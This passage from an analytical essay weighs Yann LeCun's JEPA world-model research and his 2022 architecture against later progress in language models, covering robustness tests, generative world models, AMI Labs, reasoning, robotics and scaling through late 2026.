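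LeCun was a co-author of two preprints in May 2026 that point in different directions. One gives the JEPA objective a theoretical basis. Suppose the true state of the world is a list of independent numbers z, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, and a camera turns them into images in some complicated way. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that LeJEPA's best solution recovers z from the images, up to a rotation or reflection, if z follows a bell curve and changes according to

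z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z′ is the next state, η is fresh random noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the world changes slowly.

The proof works because LeJEPA favors representations that stay similar from one moment to the next. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between z and its next value is 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.81 (0.9²) for a purely quadratic function of z and to 0.73 (0.9³) for a purely cubic one. Any nonlinear distortion makes the representation less stable, so the best representation is z itself, apart from the rotation. A machine that plans by distance in this representation will choose the same actions as one that plans with the true state.

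Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds of this general kind, only the bell curve gives this guarantee. In a test with a simulated two-joint arm, the representation explained 95% of the variation in the joint angles when they followed a bell curve, but never more than 50% when the images came from an arm pursuing goals. Most internet video shows people doing things on purpose, so it probably does not meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem also covers only the state of the world, while a planner needs to know how actions change that state. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) makes the more general point that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has recovered the underlying causes.

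Accurate prediction also does not guarantee good plans. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a bound that links a JEPA's training error to how far its plans fall short of the best ones. But such a bound does not guarantee that a model with lower training error will plan better, and *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that one-step prediction error is a poor guide to planning success. Developers therefore have to test planning directly, whereas with language models they can largely rely on a falling training error.

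The other May preprint, *stable-worldmodel*, changed one feature of Push-T at a time without retraining the models. Success rates were lower in this version of the test even before any change.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background color | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Block color | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Block size | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
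| Block shape | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

A JEPA's encoder is supposed to drop irrelevant details such as background color. An earlier experiment had suggested that LeWorldModel ignored the color of objects, since its prediction error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when one changed color. The failures most likely come from narrow training data. If every training example has the same background, the model doesn't learn to ignore changes in it. V-JEPA encoders, which learned from varied internet video, gave more robust results, which fits this explanation.

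Researchers have proposed fixes. The model in *AdaJEPA* (2026) keeps learning while it acts, which nearly doubled its success at pushing unfamiliar shapes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) addresses a problem in the training objective. When actions affect only a small part of the image, an encoder can predict well while leaving out the objects the machine has to move. Requiring the network to infer the action from its representations solved this, but the benefit for planning has not yet carried over to larger encoders.

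### How much of the 2022 design exists

The table compares LeCun's proposal with V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and LeWAM.

| Part of the design | What these systems have |
|---|---|
| Perception | A learned encoder |
| World model | A learned predictor that works over a few seconds |
| Latent variable for uncertain futures | None: one predicted outcome for each series of actions |
| Actor | Random search, or in LeWAM a policy and gradient descent |
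| Intrinsic cost | Distance from a goal image that a person supplies |
| Trained critic | None |
| Short-term memory | Recent frames only |
| Configurator | None: people choose the task |
| Hierarchy | None: people supply any subgoals |

The working parts amount to model-predictive control with a learned predictor, which is a real achievement because the predictor learns from raw images. But the missing parts would let a machine decide what to do, break a long task into steps and judge its progress without an image of the result. The missing latent variable matters less on a quiet tabletop, where the arm causes nearly everything that happens, than it would in traffic. The experiments so far therefore test JEPA as a way to train a world model, but provide little evidence about whether the whole architecture would work.

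### World models that generate pixels

Other companies build world models that produce the scene itself. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world a user can explore in real time. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) takes text, images, video and 3D data, and can generate up to a minute of video along a camera path the user controls. It can also reconstruct a real place in 3D from photographs. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more training computation and expects this to continue.

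If generative video models that predict pixels let robots plan in unfamiliar places, that would support LeCun's case for learned world models but not his case for JEPA, because he expected pixel prediction to waste capacity. It would also suggest that scaling a generative model works for video, as it did for text.

LeCun's reply is that generating video is not the same as understanding dynamics, a point he made in February 2024 after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora. A generator succeeds if it produces one plausible video, whereas a planner must predict the effects of a particular action. Steering a camera is a very limited kind of action, so a beautiful video from Atlas is weak evidence by this standard. Not everyone uses the term "world model" as LeCun does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, says the term has come to stand for everything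 current AI lacks.

The fairest test is to have both kinds of model control the same robot. Assran and colleagues did this in one of their labs with V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to the same robot data. Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. Cosmos also needed four minutes to choose each movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many options per round. Its slowness supports LeCun's argument about wasted capacity, but its lower success rate is harder to interpret, because it searched less thoroughly and, as far as the team knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

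Generative models have also improved since then, and some designs avoid the computation needed to produce video. Fu and colleagues describe Fast-WAM, a robot controller that learns from video prediction but skips generating video when it acts. If designs like this work well, they will weaken LeCun's objection to generating pixels.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's Paris-based company raised about $1.03 billion in its seed round, a startup's first major round of investment. Michael Rabbat, one of the senior researchers behind V-JEPA 2, is its vice president for world models. In September 2026 Rabbat said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has used partnerships to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

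As of December 2026, AMI Labs does not appear to have released a model or published test results for one. LeCun has continued to publish with academic colleagues, but LeWorldModel and the two May preprints list his affiliation as New York University, and none lists AMI Labs for any author. LeWorldModel and LeWAM have only 15 million and 17 million parameters, so they give little idea of what the company could build with its funding.

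## What language models did after he doubted them

While researchers tested the models LeCun had proposed, other companies kept improving language models. He had given several reasons to expect language models to fall short, some of them specific enough to check.

### Everyday physics from text

In January 2022, a month before Meta's event, LeCun gave Lex Fridman the example of an object on a table, which moves when he pushes the table. This is obvious to any listener, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains it, so even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" was "never going to learn about this".

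GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, answers the question easily, as do later models. LeCun's example was on the internet by then, so a correct answer to that exact question proves little. But the models also handle variations, such as a cup on a tray or a suitcase on a train that brakes. The simplest explanation is that he was wrong about what text contains. Although few people write that objects move with tables, many describe spilled drinks and cargo sliding around in trucks.

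Fridman made a similar point when the two spoke again in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he suggested that a model could learn about gravity from enough jokes about dropped cups. LeCun replied that most of what people learn as babies doesn't appear in any text. He conceded that a model can probably learn from reading that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but said models would have trouble with more complex situations. He didn't say which situations, so this version of his claim is harder to refute.

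His broader argument, which he made at Davos, compares the bytes in a model's training text with the bytes a child takes in through sight by age four. He has used different numbers over the years. The latest are from his September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, as given in 雷峰网's Chinese transcript, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

| Date | Training text | Capacity of the optic nerves | Child's visual input |
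|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 20 megabytes per second | 10^15 bytes |
| January 2025 | 10^14 bytes | 2 megabytes per second | 10^14 bytes |
| September 2026 | 10^14 bytes | 2 million fibers at 1 byte per second each | 10^14 bytes |

In the 2026 transcript, the four-year-old has been awake for 60,000 hours, which is impossible because four years contain only about 35,000. The number is probably a mishearing of "sixteen thousand", LeCun's usual figure. Two million fibers would carry 1.2 × 10^14 bytes in 16,000 hours, which matches the total in the transcript, but 4.3 × 10^14 bytes in 60,000 hours.

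In 2024 LeCun estimated that the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. He has since cut his estimate of the data carried by the optic nerves tenfold and raised his estimate of the text fivefold, which makes the two amounts about equal. His conclusion has not changed. The 50-to-1 gap gave some reason to think that text is too small a source, but roughly equal amounts give much less.

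When Fridman objected that text is already compressed, LeCun agreed but argued that this favors video, because self-supervised learning finds structure in redundant data and video is far more redundant than text. He may be right, but then what matters is how much useful structure a model can find, not the number of bytes. Developers also now train the leading models on images, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them.

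### Reasoning and planning

LeCun also argued that the way language models produce answers prevents them from reasoning. A model does the same amount of calculation for every token, roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce the word "yes", whether the question is if 7 is prime or if a complicated program will ever stop. People spend longer on harder questions. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that reasoning in language models was therefore "very, very primitive".

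In the same answer he mentioned the way around this limit, which is that a model does more total computation when it produces more tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers does about 10,000 times as much calculation as one that answers in a single token. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Each step can use the results of earlier ones, and the model can write a longer chain for a harder question.

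His other argument implies that long chains should fail. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.001, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. LeCun called the independence of these errors "a very strong assumption", and it fails if a model can detect and correct its mistakes. If the model corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, e falls to one in a million, and a 10,000-token answer has a 99% chance of being correct.

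Developers taught models to do this with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, the model tries a problem in coding or mathematics, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a reward if it is right. A model that checks its own work and abandons bad approaches earns more rewards. The article credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

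LeCun told Fridman that within a few years many systems would be able to plan their answers, and that their design would be extremely different from a language model's. They would search for a good answer in a space of abstract representations before turning it into words. Six months later OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length, which still wrote one token at a time.

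LeCun remains unimpressed by models that write many candidate answers and rate them. In 2026 he told Manyika that they use "a very primitive form" of search (LeCun and Manyika). He thinks the search should take place in representations instead of words. That might well be more efficient, but searching in words has achieved much more than he expected. By late 2026, agents built on language models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without some ability to plan.

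The most striking result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model, Claude, and released it in November 2026. According to an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then began to leave him "in awe", for instance by suggesting how long a chain of transformations the argument needed. A week before the release, forecasters had estimated that a proof would come in 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not update their forecasts continuously.

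The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If errors accumulated without repair, as in the formula, a language model could not contribute much to a proof of that length. Lean helps because it identifies faulty steps, so the model can try again. Software tests do the same for programs. Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations where nobody can say which move was right, and much human planning is of that kind.

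LeCun told Manyika that for a long time AI would work with scientists as a PhD student works with an advisor. That fairly describes how Alpöge and Claude's work on the proof began, but Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### The physical world

Language models have achieved less with robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is a good score for a model not specialized for controlling robots, and it suggests that some of what such models learn elsewhere helps them control a body. But simulators simplify friction, wear and sensor faults, and a success rate does not show how quickly a model would improve with practice.

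Google DeepMind uses specialized models for robotics. It built its first Gemini Robotics models in 2025 by training its general-purpose model, Gemini, further to output movements as well as text. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), the company reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A test on real hardware in a factory is stronger evidence than a simulation, but production-line work is repetitive, and the robot still failed about once in 25 attempts. The result doesn't show how well the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen, or how much training data a new job would require.

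LeCun's complaint is mostly about that last question. In his ECCV keynote, he said that imitation learning takes enormous amounts of data and works only for the task the data covers. He said companies have billions of hours of driving data, but nobody has a "level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. Transformer reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A teenager who practices for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars drove many of those miles carrying paying passengers, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

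### World models inside language models

Fridman suggested that a language model with a good enough world model could write something profound one token at a time. LeCun replied that this assumes the language model has a world model. Researchers have looked for world models inside networks that only predict the next token, and have found mixed evidence.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, similar to a language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. According to Transformer, the network learned to represent the board internally and used that representation to play. The researchers confirmed this by altering the representation, after which the network predicted moves that suited the new position.

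Another team trained networks on turn-by-turn driving directions from New York taxi rides. The networks predicted the directions almost perfectly, but the map implied by their predictions was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. When the researchers closed a small share of the streets to force detours, the networks made many more mistakes. A network can therefore predict well with a bad map as long as nothing unusual happens. Both experiments used small networks that learned from a single kind of data, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the largest language models' world models.

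In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot will press a sticky door button ten times, and can choose as its goal either to open the door at most six times or to open it more than six times. If it chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, its choice reveals whether it expects the button to work more than about 65% of the time. The observer can narrow this estimate by offering goals with numbers other than six, and can repeat the process for other actions. To achieve longer and more complex goals, the agent needs a more accurate model.

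The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which a robot usually can't. Within that limit, it supports LeCun's view that a capable agent needs a world model. But it holds for any training method, so it gives no reason to prefer his method, and the world model does not have to be a separate module. If language models become sufficiently general agents, they must have acquired a world model.

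### How much of the progress was scale

Jared Kaplan, whose team measured the effects of scaling in 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

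That limit is still about 300 times GPT-3's computation. According to the 2020 formula, such an increase cuts the prediction error by about a quarter. That is a substantial reduction, but nobody knows how much it would improve a model's abilities. Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

His account fits LeCun's 2022 statement that scaling is "necessary but not sufficient". But the publicly known new methods, such as long chains of thought and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, improved language models rather than replacing them. LeCun could count these methods among the missing concepts, but they are not the ones he was looking for.

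Many experts shared his doubts about scaling. In a survey of 475 people published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the results in this section, so the figure may be out of date. In a 2026 interview quoted by Transformer, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Neither figure measures support for LeCun's alternative.

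### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun accepts that language models have become good at these tasks but disputes how much this matters. In the September keynote he granted that AI writes code, does mathematics and wins mathematical olympiads. He then asked what a general-purpose home robot would look like, and pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher almost without being taught. In Seoul the next month, according to 凤凰网, he said language had turned out to be easy for machines, unlike the real world.

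In the keynote he proposed measuring intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task, ideally with no practice, and by how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. In his view, a system trained for a task in advance is only following a recipe. He again rejected "general" intelligence as a target and added that skills also differ between people. He said he can learn some saxophone and electric piano but could never become a jazz pianist like McCoy Tyner.

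LeCun has emphasized fast learning since 2022, when the teenage driver was already his main example. But his target then also included reasoning and planning, and in January 2025 he still said language models could do neither. At ECCV he said text alone would not be enough, however well a model scored in mathematics and programming. He still requires reasoning, but he now puts much more weight on fast learning and the physical world, where language models are weakest.

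The Riemann proof, which came two months after the keynote, poses a problem even for this standard. He had defined intelligence as what someone does in an unfamiliar situation, and nobody could have trained Claude on a proof that did not yet exist. He attributes the models' success in mathematics to predictable sequences, but few people expected this proof. Language models can also learn a new text task from a few examples in a prompt, which is fast learning by his own measure. He can still reply that no robot learns household chores as quickly as his ten-year-old.
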